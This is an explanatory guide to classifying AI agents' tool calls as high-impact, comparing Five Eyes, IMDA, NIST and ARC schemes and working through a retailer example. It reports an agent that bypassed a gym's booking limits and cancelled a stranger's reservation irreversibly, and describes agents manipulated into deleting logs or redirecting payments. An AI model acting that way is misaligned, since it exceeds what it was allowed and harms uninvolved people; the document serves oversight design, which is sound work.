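# How to Classify the Actions of AI Agents as High-Impact

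## What counts as an agent's action, and why some are singled out

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. Businesses run agents that answer customers, write code and process invoices. Most steps do little damage if they go wrong, such as looking up an order, reading a policy page or drafting a reply. In a few steps, the agent pays somebody, deletes something or tells a customer something that the business then has to honour. Security agencies now ask that a person approve "high-impact" actions before an agent takes them, but leave each organisation to decide which actions qualify.

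Having a person approve every action is impractical. Suppose a hypothetical retailer has one agent that handles refunds, supplier records and customer email, and the agent makes 5,000 tool calls a day. Checking each call for thirty seconds would take almost 42 hours every day, and thirty seconds is not long enough to check much. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the GPT-4 period, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out that a user who has to approve many decisions must approve each one quickly, and so thinks less about it. They leave open how to determine which interactions need approval, and whether some, such as forming a legal contract, always do.

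### Agents, tools and tool calls

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot move money or delete a file by itself. It needs tools, which are functions in other software that a developer has connected to it, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment service. The agent runs the model and its tools in a loop.

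1. The surrounding software gives the model the goal, the history so far and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, for example the refund tool with an order number and an amount of £40.
3. The software runs the request on the real system, using a credential that somebody has given the agent.
4. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next request or stops.

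A tool call is one such request run on a real system. Researchers describe tool calls in different ways. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) treats an action as a pair (z, v), where z is the tool and v its arguments. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for checking actions before they run, uses seven fields: a category, the tool's name, a description, the parameters, the raw payload (such as the text of a command), an optional session identifier and a timestamp.

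Neither version has a field for the authority behind the call. An example in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* shows why one is needed. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The tool, arguments and target would be the same if an administrator had asked. For classification, then, an action is one tool call with its arguments, its target and the authority under which it runs.

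### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA separates two properties that people often run together. An agent's action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and on its permissions for those tools. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent:

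| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees directory listings, needs approval to read a particular file, cannot write files or reach the web | Browses the web and changes files, with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features on its own |

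Developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far the design lets an agent operate without its user, and treats it as separable from capability. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how much it involves a person.

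Whether an action is high-impact depends on the agent's action-space, not its autonomy. An agent that reads the retailer's stock figures all night without supervision, but cannot change them, has plenty of autonomy and can do little damage. An agent that follows a rigid refund script but can pay out any sum has hardly any autonomy, yet one wrong refund could empty an account. Autonomy still matters when an organisation decides how to handle an action, because it affects how likely an error is. Requiring a person to approve refunds above some amount reduces the agent's autonomy over those refunds, while removing the refund tool shrinks its action-space. Shavit and colleagues see a place for both measures, but warn that an agent barred from an action could use an email it is still allowed to send to persuade a person to take the action instead.

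### Why the call is the unit to classify

Rating tools is simpler than rating individual calls. An organisation has perhaps dozens of tools but thousands of calls a day, and it can rate the tools before the agent runs. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each tool a fixed weight: 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1.0 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible writes and 5.0 if it makes irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. The weights feed a risk score for the whole agent. The paper notes that simply adding them gives a large total to a harmless indexing agent with dozens of read-only endpoints. Forty internal endpoints would weigh as much as four tools for wiring money. The paper therefore bounds the sum, but a transfer of £50 and one of £500,000 still both carry a weight of 5.0.

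Younesi uses a finer unit, the individual proposed call. The paper is mainly about reducing the use of large models. A small local model proposes each call, and a gate decides whether to run it or hand the step to a stronger model, based partly on the call's risk tier.

| Tier | What the call does | Examples from Younesi |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads, and changes nothing outside | Searching a calendar |
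| R1 | Makes a reversible, low-impact change | Drafting an email without sending it; renaming a file in the user's own workspace |
| R2 | Makes a change that outsiders can see, or that bears on money or privacy | Emailing someone outside the organisation; sharing a file externally |
| R3 | Destroys something, or is hard to reverse | Permanently deleting a file; deleting emails in bulk |

An action's tier depends on how reversible it is and on its blast radius, which is how much it can affect. The tier applies to a specific tool call, including its arguments, so a narrow read and a bulk export through the same tool get different tiers. At the retailer, a single missing filter might be the only difference between looking up one customer's address to answer her email and pulling every customer's address.

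Under the scheme's one-line descriptions, a bulk export could pass as R0 because it changes nothing in the system it reads from. Younesi's accompanying notes rate it higher, but an organisation that copied only the descriptions could misclassify it. Younesi offers the tiers as a research annotation, not a security standard. The experiments give no reason to treat them as a standard, and the case for rating the call rests on the examples. With the stronger model taking 30.8 per cent of steps, the gate completed 82.7 per cent of 52 test tasks whether or not it had the risk information. Wrong actions at R2 or above differed by one step, and the test contained no R3 actions.

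In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) changed one property at a time in 157 recorded agent runs, keeping the user's goal and the tools as close to the original as they could. They varied how harmful the direct output is (including how much money moves), how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable the target is, how much else depends on the target, whether anyone can intercept the action, and whether anyone can undo it. In one variation, the agent still has to shut down a computer at midnight, but the computer now runs an intensive-care monitor instead of video-editing software. The call's arguments could be identical in both versions even though the target differs, so an action's definition has to include its target.

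Rating a whole agent does not identify which of its actions are high-impact. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores a hypothetical tool-using agent under human supervision and places it in Tier 3, High Risk, chiefly because it calls outside services and so has several paths by which data can leak. Most tool-using agents call outside services, so a great many will land in the same tier, presumably including the retailer's agent. From that rating, its managers would know to assess the agent thoroughly before launch, but not which of today's 5,000 calls to stop.

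*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) makes a good case for assessing whole deployments rather than single actions. It defines a deployment as a particular version of a model with its tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner at a particular time. An agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials, and a rating of the product would miss that difference. With such profiles, a bank can list what it is running, a supervisor can compare banks, and a new tool or wider credentials can void an earlier assurance. But a profile still depends on a classification of actions, because it lists permitted and prohibited classes of action, and one of its autonomy tiers has a person approve "every material action".

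Organisations can also rate the use case or the type of task. IMDA recommends rating use cases when deciding where to deploy agents, and describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its own IT tickets by type. The agent handles password resets and access requests, which are in the lowest tier, without an engineer, and does not handle permission modifications, which are in the highest. But granting an access request often means modifying a permission, and only the action's arguments show whether the request concerns a shared folder or an administrator's account.

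### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, which together with Australia form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They published it on 1 May 2026. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls it the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. On human approval the agencies recommend that:

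- no agent carries out a high-impact action on its own without prior human approval;
- system designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when an action needs approval;
- a person reviews or approves actions where an error would cost a lot, such as system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network) or deletion of critical records;
- requests to delete logs or audit records wait in quarantine until a person has approved them;
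- organisations classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and apply safeguards to match.

Impact is how bad the result is if the action is wrong, and likelihood is the chance that it is wrong or misused. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the effect.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping the decision about approval away from the agent. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on their altered scenarios. When they removed the pre-execution review, models acted unsafely in 52.3 per cent of the cases they had previously handled safely, so they often failed to make up for the missing check by being more cautious. Where there was no safe way to do what the user asked, even frontier models acted unsafely in 27 to 40 per cent of cases. Language models helped to build these scenarios and judged the answers, so the percentages do not carry over to a working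 deployment. Still, an operator who lets the agent decide when to ask is relying on judgement that was inconsistent in these tests.

The agencies do not define "high impact", and their examples do not settle what it means. "Deletion of critical records" leaves "critical" undefined. Network egress is even less helpful as an example, because every email the retailer's agent sends to a customer leaves the network, so a literal reading would require a person to review all of them. The agencies presumably mean something narrower, but they do not say what. They also give no scales for impact, likelihood and reversibility, and no rule for combining them, so an organisation cannot tell from the guidance whether an action with severe but easily reversible effects counts. IMDA is more concrete, but its examples are similarly broad. The irreversible actions it says may need approval include making payments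 and sending communications, which are most of what the retailer's agent does.

The gap is defensible because the agencies write for governments, critical infrastructure and ordinary industry at once, and a £5,000 payment matters far less to a ministry than to a corner shop. But software cannot enforce a term like "high-impact" without a more precise rule. The agencies also recommend a central point that checks identity and authorisation for each request when it runs. That would be the natural place to hold a call until it is approved, but the rule for holding it must rely on what is known before the call runs.

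### Seven kinds of effect

Such a rule has to start from what the call would change. An action can affect seven things, and the retailer's agent could touch every one of them:

- People: somebody's safety, livelihood or fair treatment, as when the agent turns down a refund for a customer in hardship.
- Money: payments, refunds, prices and commitments to spend.
- Access: who or what can get into a system, such as a new login for a supplier.
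- Systems: whether software and equipment keep working, for instance after a mass update to the order database.
- Data: records that the agent reveals, alters or destroys.
- Legal duties: obligations that the firm takes on or breaches, such as an emailed promise to replace faulty goods.
- Other agents: tasks, instructions or permissions that the agent passes on, say to a courier's booking agent.

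A single call can fall under several of these. When the agent changes the bank details in a supplier's record, it edits one field of data, and the next payment run sends the supplier's money to the new account.

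## Setting the test for high impact

An organisation can decide whether an action is high-impact in four steps:

1. Name the worst credible result of the action.
2. Rate the severity of that result in each of the seven effect categories, from 1 (trivial) to 4 (severe), as if nobody could undo it.
3. Lower a rating where the organisation can undo the effect, and raise it where the action reaches many people, records or systems.
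4. Apply a fixed rule that turns the seven ratings into one tier.

Published schemes differ most over step 4, and over whether the chance of an error should count as well as the damage.

### Rating one action

Suppose an email asks the retailer's agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent makes the change. The email could be from a fraudster, so the worst credible result is that the next payment run sends the fraudster the £80,000 that the retailer owes the supplier.

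The word "credible" rules out results that need several unrelated failures. An assessor who reasons that without the £80,000 the supplier might go bankrupt, and that its other customers might then run out of stock, will put every action in the top tier. The assessor need only assume that this one call is wrong, or that somebody has tricked the agent into making it, and follow the effect until something stops it. A limit that software enforces, such as a cap on any single payment, counts as stopping it. A person's check should not count, because the tier is supposed to determine whether a person has to check. If the retailer rates the change as harmless because the accounts team phones suppliers about new bank details, somebody will eventually use the low rating to justify stopping the calls.

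After steps 2 and 3, the ratings could look like this:

| Effect category | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | The change threatens nobody's safety, livelihood or fair treatment |
| Money | 4 | The retailer loses £80,000 and still owes the supplier |
| Access | 1 | Nobody gains a login or a permission |
| Systems | 1 | Everything keeps running |
| Data | 2 | One field is wrong, but the change history holds the old value |
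| Legal duties | 2 | The retailer pays the supplier late |
| Other agents | 1 | The agent passes no task on |

Reversibility lowers the data rating but not the money rating. Anyone with access can restore the old account number in seconds, but that does not bring back the £80,000. The retailer needs the receiving bank's help to recover the money, and the fraudster may already have emptied the account. A sensible rule is to lower a rating by one level only if the organisation can undo the effect on its own before it hurts anyone. Somebody also has to notice the problem in time, and a supplier might take a month to complain about a missing payment.

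*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, also rates individual actions by their stakes and reversibility. It suggests that an organisation measure stakes by the money at risk, the number of third parties affected and the exposure to regulators. It suggests measuring reversibility by whether an automated rollback exists, how long reversal stays possible and whether outsiders can see the action. Bahidika lets each organisation set the exact values, provided that it documents them and an auditor can check them.

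The summary table in that paper shows why reversibility works better as an adjustment than as a separate trigger. Its strictest tier, for actions that an agent may not take alone, covers anything "catastrophic or irreversible". A sent email is irreversible, so read literally, this tier would stop an agent from sending a customer a thank-you email on its own. Bahidika does not intend this, and elsewhere puts a templated customer reply two tiers lower. Assessors can avoid the problem by starting from severity, because a trivial effect is still trivial if it is permanent.

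Reach, the number of people an action affects, can raise its rating. Telling one customer the wrong returns deadline is a nuisance, while telling 30,000 could tie up the retailer's staff for weeks. The organisation should decide in advance how many people must be affected for a rating to go up a level, or assessors will each choose their own number. Financial losses need no separate adjustment for reach if the assessor rates the total. A call that wrongly refunds £40 to each of 1,000 people is a £40,000 error, and raising its rating again for reach would count those people twice.

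### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

Assessors also need prompts, or they will miss effects that they have never seen. IMDA provides a useful set in version 1.5 of its framework. It treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and lists factors for each:

| Factors affecting impact | Factors affecting likelihood |
|---|---|
| How well the domain and use case tolerate error, and how many critical business processes the agent supports | How much of the workflow the agent decides for itself |
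| Access to sensitive data, especially if the agent's memory lasts from one session to the next | How many steps the task has, and how much analysis each one needs |
| Access to external systems, to which the agent could leak data or send too many requests | Access to external systems, which exposes the agent to attack |
| Whether the agent can only read or can also make changes, and how wide a range of actions it has | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
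| Whether anyone can easily reverse the agent's changes | How complex the whole system is, for example whether several agents interact |

IMDA's remarks on reversibility are the most useful for rating single actions. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. For example, it compares an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

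The lists are meant for choosing use cases, though, and do not turn directly into ratings. IMDA gives no scores or rule for combining the factors, and none of the factors measures the number of people affected or the money at stake. Access to external systems appears under both impact and likelihood, with a sound reason for each. An agent that sends data to another company's service can leak it there, and an agent that reads web pages can encounter a prompt injection, which is text written to hijack its instructions. But an organisation that scored every factor and multiplied impact by likelihood would count the same connection twice.

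Several factors, such as the vendor and the system's complexity, are also the same for every call the retailer's agent makes, so they help only in choosing the use case.

### Whether likelihood belongs in the tier

The argument for including likelihood is that approvers have limited attention and should focus it where failures happen. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 100 refunds a day, averaging £40, and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Those errors cost up to £80 a day, or £29,200 a year. Suppose it also changes supplier bank details 250 times a year, and one change in 10,000 sends £80,000 to the wrong account. The expected loss is £2,000 a year. On these invented figures, the refunds cost almost fifteen times as much, yet under a test based on impact alone the approver would check the bank detail changes and not the refunds. This is presumably why the Five Eyes agencies include likelihood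 in their advice.

The same calculation shows the problem with including likelihood in the tier. The average loss is £2,000 a year, but in any actual year the retailer loses either nothing or £80,000 in an afternoon. The problem gets worse on the coarse scales that organisations tend to use. If the assessor scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiplies them, a severe result that almost never happens, such as the theft of a supplier's payment, scores 4 × 1 = 4. A minor mistake that happens occasionally, such as a wrong delivery date, also scores 4 (2 × 2), so both would get the same treatment.

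The figure of one in 10,000 is also made up, and the retailer would have great trouble replacing it with a real one. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if something has not failed in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that fewer than one change in 10,000 goes wrong, the retailer would therefore need about 30,000 changes in a row without an error. At 250 changes a year that would take 120 years, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then. Running 30,000 simulated changes instead would measure errors only on the requests that the retailer's testers thought of. Fraudsters will think of others and aim at the actions that pay best. The chance of misuse therefore depends partly on an action's impact, and a lack of past incidents is weak evidence that misuse is unlikely.

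Medical-device makers face a similar difficulty with software faults, and one accepted method is to assume that the software will fail and assess the consequences. The US government takes a comparable approach to its computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, sorts systems by potential impact alone. Agencies consider threats and vulnerabilities afterwards, when they assess the risk.

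In IMDA's case study, Dayos also left likelihood out when it sorted its IT tickets. It scored each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of tickets fell into the lowest tier, 30 per cent into the middle and 10 per cent into the highest. The review criterion is odd in a measure of harm, because an action does the same damage whether or not it happens too fast for anyone to watch. It makes sense for deciding what to do with a ticket once its severity is known.

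Likelihood is also best recorded next to the tier, where the organisation can use it to decide how often to sample calls, where to improve the agent and whether an agent should do the job. A high error rate could reasonably raise an action's tier if it is based on thousands of real cases, as the retailer's refund figure soon would be. But no estimate should lower the tier of an action whose worst credible result is severe. Likelihood still has some influence on the tier, because calling a result "credible" is a rough judgement about probability. That judgement only excludes far-fetched results, and it does not require anyone to choose between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

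### Combining the ratings

The bank-details change has ratings of 1, 4, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their mean is 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.71, and their maximum is 4. On a four-level scale, the mean puts the action nearest to level 2, while the maximum puts it at level 4, the highest.

The mean gives the wrong answer here because it lets harmless effects cancel a severe one. The retailer loses the same amount of money whether or not anyone gains a login. For the mean to reach 3 with money at 4, the other six ratings would have to add up to 17, so nearly all of them would have to be 3 as well. An action rated 2 in every category would rank above the bank-details change, although it could do no serious harm. The mean also depends on how many categories the scheme has. If the retailer added an eighth category and rated this action 1 in it, the mean would fall to 1.63 even though the action had not changed.

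Weighting the scores does not solve this. Doubling the weight of money raises the mean for the bank-details change to 16 ÷ 8 = 2, but lowers it for an action that endangers somebody's safety and costs nothing. An average makes sense when a good score in one area makes up for a bad score in another, as with exam marks. Effects on different people and different assets mostly do not offset each other.

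The maximum rule, under which the highest rating sets the tier, has the opposite weakness, because every added category gives an action another chance to reach the top tier. Suppose that 10 per cent of actions score 4 in each category, independently of the other categories. Then 27 per cent of actions reach the top tier with three categories, 52 per cent with seven and 72 per cent with twelve. Real effects overlap, so the true shares would be lower but would still rise with each category. If half of its calls needed approval, the retailer would have to review 2,500 calls a day.

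Using the maximum also ignores how ratings add up. An action rated 3 in five categories gets the same tier as an action rated 3 in only one, although most people would worry more about the first. An organisation can address this with a written exception, for instance that three ratings of 3 count as a 4. This should stay the only exception, because each further one makes the result harder to predict.

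#### The high water mark in US government systems

The US government has used a maximum rule for its computer systems for two decades. Under FIPS 199, an agency considers what would follow from a loss of confidentiality (somebody sees information they should not), integrity (somebody improperly changes or destroys it) or availability (people cannot get at it). NIST sets one of three levels for each, according to how bad the effect would be:

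| Level | Adverse effect | The organisation's work | Financial loss | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | It performs its primary functions, noticeably less well | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | It performs its primary functions, significantly less well | Significant | Significant, but no loss of life or serious life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform one or more primary functions | Major | Severe or catastrophic, involving loss of life or serious life-threatening injury |

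A system usually holds several types of information, and its impact level for each of the three objectives is the highest level among those types. One of NIST's examples is a power plant's system for controlling electricity distribution at a large military installation. A leak of its sensor data would do no harm, but tampering with the data or losing access to it would have a high impact. The system also holds routine administrative information, for which the impact would be low on all three objectives. The system's levels are therefore low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak about the system itself could do more harm than a leak of either type of information.

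This still leaves three levels for one system. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, reduces them to one by again taking the highest, which it calls the "high water mark". The power system is high-impact because at least one of its levels is high. NIST explains in a footnote that the three objectives depend on each other, so a compromise of one usually ends up affecting the others.

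That reason applies only partly to agents' actions. The bank-details change begins as a data problem and becomes a money problem, but an assessor who has followed the effect to its end has already counted the loss under money. A better reason for using the highest category rating with actions is that a low rating in one category does not reduce a severe effect in another.

Federal experience suggests that a maximum rule need not push most things into the top tier. *Agencies Need to Improve Controls over Selected High-Impact Systems* (2016), by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, describes high-impact systems as holding information whose loss could cause catastrophic harm. Nextgov's *High-impact federal systems are vulnerable and under constant assault* (2016) reports that GAO counted 912 of them at 24 agencies, almost 10 per cent of those agencies' systems. FIPS 200 takes the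 maximum over only three objectives, and the top level is hard to reach because it requires harm such as a death or the loss of a primary function.

The figure depends on the levels that agencies gave their own systems, which weakens it as evidence because a high rating means more work. GAO counted 83 controls beyond those required for low and moderate systems, and some agencies may have rated a borderline system as moderate to avoid them. Agencies have nevertheless kept the levels, and CISA's *FY25 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025), a reporting template from the US cybersecurity agency, still includes the number of systems at each one.

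CNSS, which sets the rules for US national security systems, rejected the high water mark. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) adopts FIPS 199 but keeps the levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. CNSS argues that this matches safeguards to systems more precisely and leaves less to adjust afterwards. A system that must never go down but holds nothing secret needs backups more than encryption, but a single "high" rating doesn't show that.

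CNSS has a good point, but it is choosing from long catalogues of safeguards, whereas software that decides whether to hold a tool call needs a single answer. An organisation can get that answer and keep the detail if it uses the highest rating to set the tier and stores all seven ratings with it. The approver of the bank-details change then sees that the rating of 4 is for money, and knows to phone the supplier instead of checking the database.

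#### A maximum rule for AI agents

A recent scheme for AI agents shows how a maximum rule goes wrong when the top ratings are easy to reach. Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* in July 2026. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, which Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* sorts into four groups:

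| Group | Dimension | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and decision power | Autonomy | No real-time oversight |
| | Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise |
| | Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops without human involvement |
| Action authority and reach | Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions |
| | System reach | Cross-domain or third-party systems |
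| | Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing |
| Persistence and control | Persistence | Long-term memory |
| | Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects |
| | Control authority | Directs fleets of other agents |
| Data authority and confidentiality | Data sensitivity | Regulated data or the organisation's most valuable data |
| | Aggregation risk | Harm from combining data across sessions or inferring new facts from it |
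| | Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes by which data can leave |

An agent is in the High tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or has the highest of five autonomy levels. Otherwise, it is Medium if its highest score is 2, and Low only if it scores 1 on every dimension. Liu and colleagues also calculate the mean score and write that it helps to separate Medium from Low, but their cut-off of 1.5 never changes the result. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension has a mean of exactly 1, and an agent with even one 2 is already Medium.

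They defend the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. In their example, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but belongs in the High tier because it handles regulated data. They accept that critics may find the rule too restrictive, but answer that early warnings help developers build lasting guardrails.

The problem is the criteria for scoring a 3. The retailer's agent emails the public and handles customers' personal data, which the law regulates, so it would score 3 at least twice, even without considering what it does with refunds. The unsupervised agent that only reads stock figures would also be High, on autonomy alone. Because autonomy bears mostly on likelihood, a maximum rule that includes it can put an agent in the top tier even when no severe effect has been identified.

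ARC's examples confirm the upward drift in ratings. Liu and colleagues score a typical profile for each of seven types of agent, and four come out High, three Medium and none Low. The Medium group includes a question-answering assistant and a tool that suggests code for a programmer to accept or ignore.

These profiles are illustrations, not a test. The scores describe typical deployments and come from the framework's creators, who report no trial in which separate assessors rated the same agent. They say members of their community stress-tested a list of capabilities for coding assistants, but give no results. They also name subjective scoring as a main limitation. Their profile of a transaction agent shows the problem. They describe this type of agent as executing payments and purchases, and their rubric gives a 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions, yet the profile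 scores 1 for action authority. It also scores 1 for reversibility, which means "fully reversible". The profile is rated Medium, but correcting the action authority score alone would have made it High.

The Responsible AI Institute is a membership organisation that promotes the tool to companies as a source of documentation for regulators. It therefore has an interest in the tool's success, but the rubric is public, so anyone can check its rule.

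### Writing thresholds that assessors read alike

Under a maximum rule, the top ratings need precise wording, because one loose phrase in one category is enough to put too many actions in the top tier. FIPS 199 contains both precise and loose wording. Two people will usually agree on whether an accident could kill somebody, or whether an agency could still perform a primary function, but they will not agree on what counts as a "minor", "significant" or "major" financial loss, because NIST gives no amounts. NIST was writing for every civilian agency and told each to apply the definitions in its own context, whereas a single firm can write more exact definitions.

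A bad threshold for the retailer would copy the federal wording:

> Rate money 4 if the action could cause a major financial loss.

Three assessors can all apply the sentence correctly and still rate the bank-details change differently. One sees that it edits a field and moves no money, and rates it 1. Another considers the payment run, works out that £80,000 is 0.4 per cent of the retailer's yearly revenue, and rates it 3 because that seems significant but not major. A third remembers the last fraud and rates it 4.

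A better threshold would be:

> The money rating is 4 if one wrong call could lead the retailer to pay, or commit to pay, £50,000 or more in total. The total includes every payment that would follow before the next monthly check of supplier accounts, with nothing subtracted for money the retailer might get back.

The amount is an example, and a larger firm would choose a higher one. The rest of the wording settles the points on which the three assessors differed. "Could lead the retailer to pay out" covers a call that moves no money itself, and "in total" means that assessors must rate the invoices together. They stop counting at the next monthly check. The test's last sentence leaves recovery to step 3, so that nobody lowers the rating for it twice. All three assessors now have to look up the same figure, which is the amount the retailer is due to pay this supplier before the next check.

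Software with access to the accounts can look up that figure too, before the call runs. The threshold should also state what happens without that access. A careful default is to treat an unknown amount as £50,000 or more, so that the call goes to a person.

This wording also keeps the top tier small. A £40 refund cannot reach £50,000, so none of the day's 100 refunds goes to an approver because of the money involved, but a change to a large supplier's bank details does. Under the bad wording, a nervous assessor could have put both in the top tier. The retailer can check the effect by applying its draft thresholds to one recorded day of 5,000 calls and counting how many reach 4. If hundreds do, somebody should read a sample of them. They may be harmless calls that reach 4 only because a phrase is vague, in which case the phrase needs changing. If they could do severe damage, the retailer should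 reduce what the agent can do, because raising the threshold would only hide the problem.

The people who write a threshold are poor judges of whether it is clear, because they know what they meant. The retailer could give the draft and twenty recorded calls to two employees who didn't help write it, have them rate the calls separately, and rewrite any sentence they interpret differently. Some of the calls should be hard to rate, such as a change to the bank details of a supplier the retailer currently owes nothing.

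## Effects on people, money and legal duties

The retailer can restore a deleted file from its own backup, but it can't on its own undo a payment that has reached somebody else's account or a promise that a customer has already read. Effects on people, money and legal duties mostly occur outside the organisation, so an assessor has to find out who the action affects and what they could lose.

### People

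Assessing an action's effects on people means identifying who could end up worse off if the decision is wrong, and what they would lose. That person might be the customer writing to the agent, the employee whose name is at the bottom of the email, or someone who has never heard of the agent.

European data protection law offers a partial test for high-impact actions. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted in the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. The UK version calls a decision with either kind of effect a "significant decision", according to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*,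 guidance from the UK's data protection regulator.

Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party Publishes Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* notes that the GDPR defines neither kind of effect. The Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, tried to clarify both. *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy, gives some of the Working Party's examples.

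| | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | The decision affects a person's legal status or rights, which for the Working Party include rights under a contract | Refusing a benefit, visa or permit; working out the tax somebody owes; issuing a fine |
| Similarly significant effect | The decision has an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices | Refusing credit for a large purchase; prices that shut somebody out of a service; automated advertising aimed at a vulnerable person |

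The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped that amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomed the move.

Article 22 is a useful starting point for rating an agent's actions, but the retailer could not adopt it unchanged. "Legal effects" is too broad. If rights under a contract count, every refused refund qualifies, even for a £4 phone case. "Similarly significant" is closer to what an assessor needs, because the Working Party wanted effects that are more than trivial. But Article 22 covers decisions about a person, and if an agent tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use, that answer could kill her even though it is hardly a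 decision about her. Article 22 is also limited to decisions that software makes alone, so whether it applies depends partly on whether a person was involved. The retailer needs a test it can use before deciding whether to involve anyone.

These facts should raise the rating for people:

- The effect concerns somebody's health, job, home or access to a service they rely on.
- The person is not part of the conversation and cannot object.
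- Nobody will tell the person what happened.
- The person is short of money, ill or otherwise less able to absorb the loss.

Effects on livelihood are easy to miss because the agent may only rank people. IMDA describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. X0PA also trains recruiters to expect certain mistakes, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path. If the retailer used such an agent and its recruiter read only the top twenty applications, ranking an applicant twenty-first would in effect reject them. The assessor should therefore rate the ranking's impact according to how the recruiter uses it.

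#### The gym waiting list

A case from Australia in August 2026 shows the need for a separate rule covering people outside the conversation. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw and asked it to book gym classes. The agent found that the booking system did not enforce the limits on the gym's website, and booked him further ahead than the gym allows.

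Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top, according to the original report by the broadcaster ABC, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). The agent told him that the system didn't check who was cancelling whose reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

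Andrew asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not. Cyber Daily quotes the agent's explanation that the person would have to rejoin at the back of the list. The agent apologised and said it would use a dry run in future. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that Andrew then had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw. Nobody has identified the person who lost the place, and there is no sign that anyone told them why.

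The company behind the booking software declined to discuss specific security matters, so the details rest on Andrew's account and his agent's messages. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but no Australian regulator or police force had called it an attack. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published advice recommending that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly where they may involve other users. ASD was responding to the ABC report, so its advice does not independently confirm the story.

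The cancellation would rate very low on severity alone. Almost no money was involved, and most people get over a missed gym class the same day. It would not meet the Article 22 test either. But neither Andrew nor his agent knew who the other person was or why they wanted the place, and an identical call on a hospital's waiting list could delay someone's scan.

The retailer's money threshold already treats an unknown amount as a large one, and the same default works for people:

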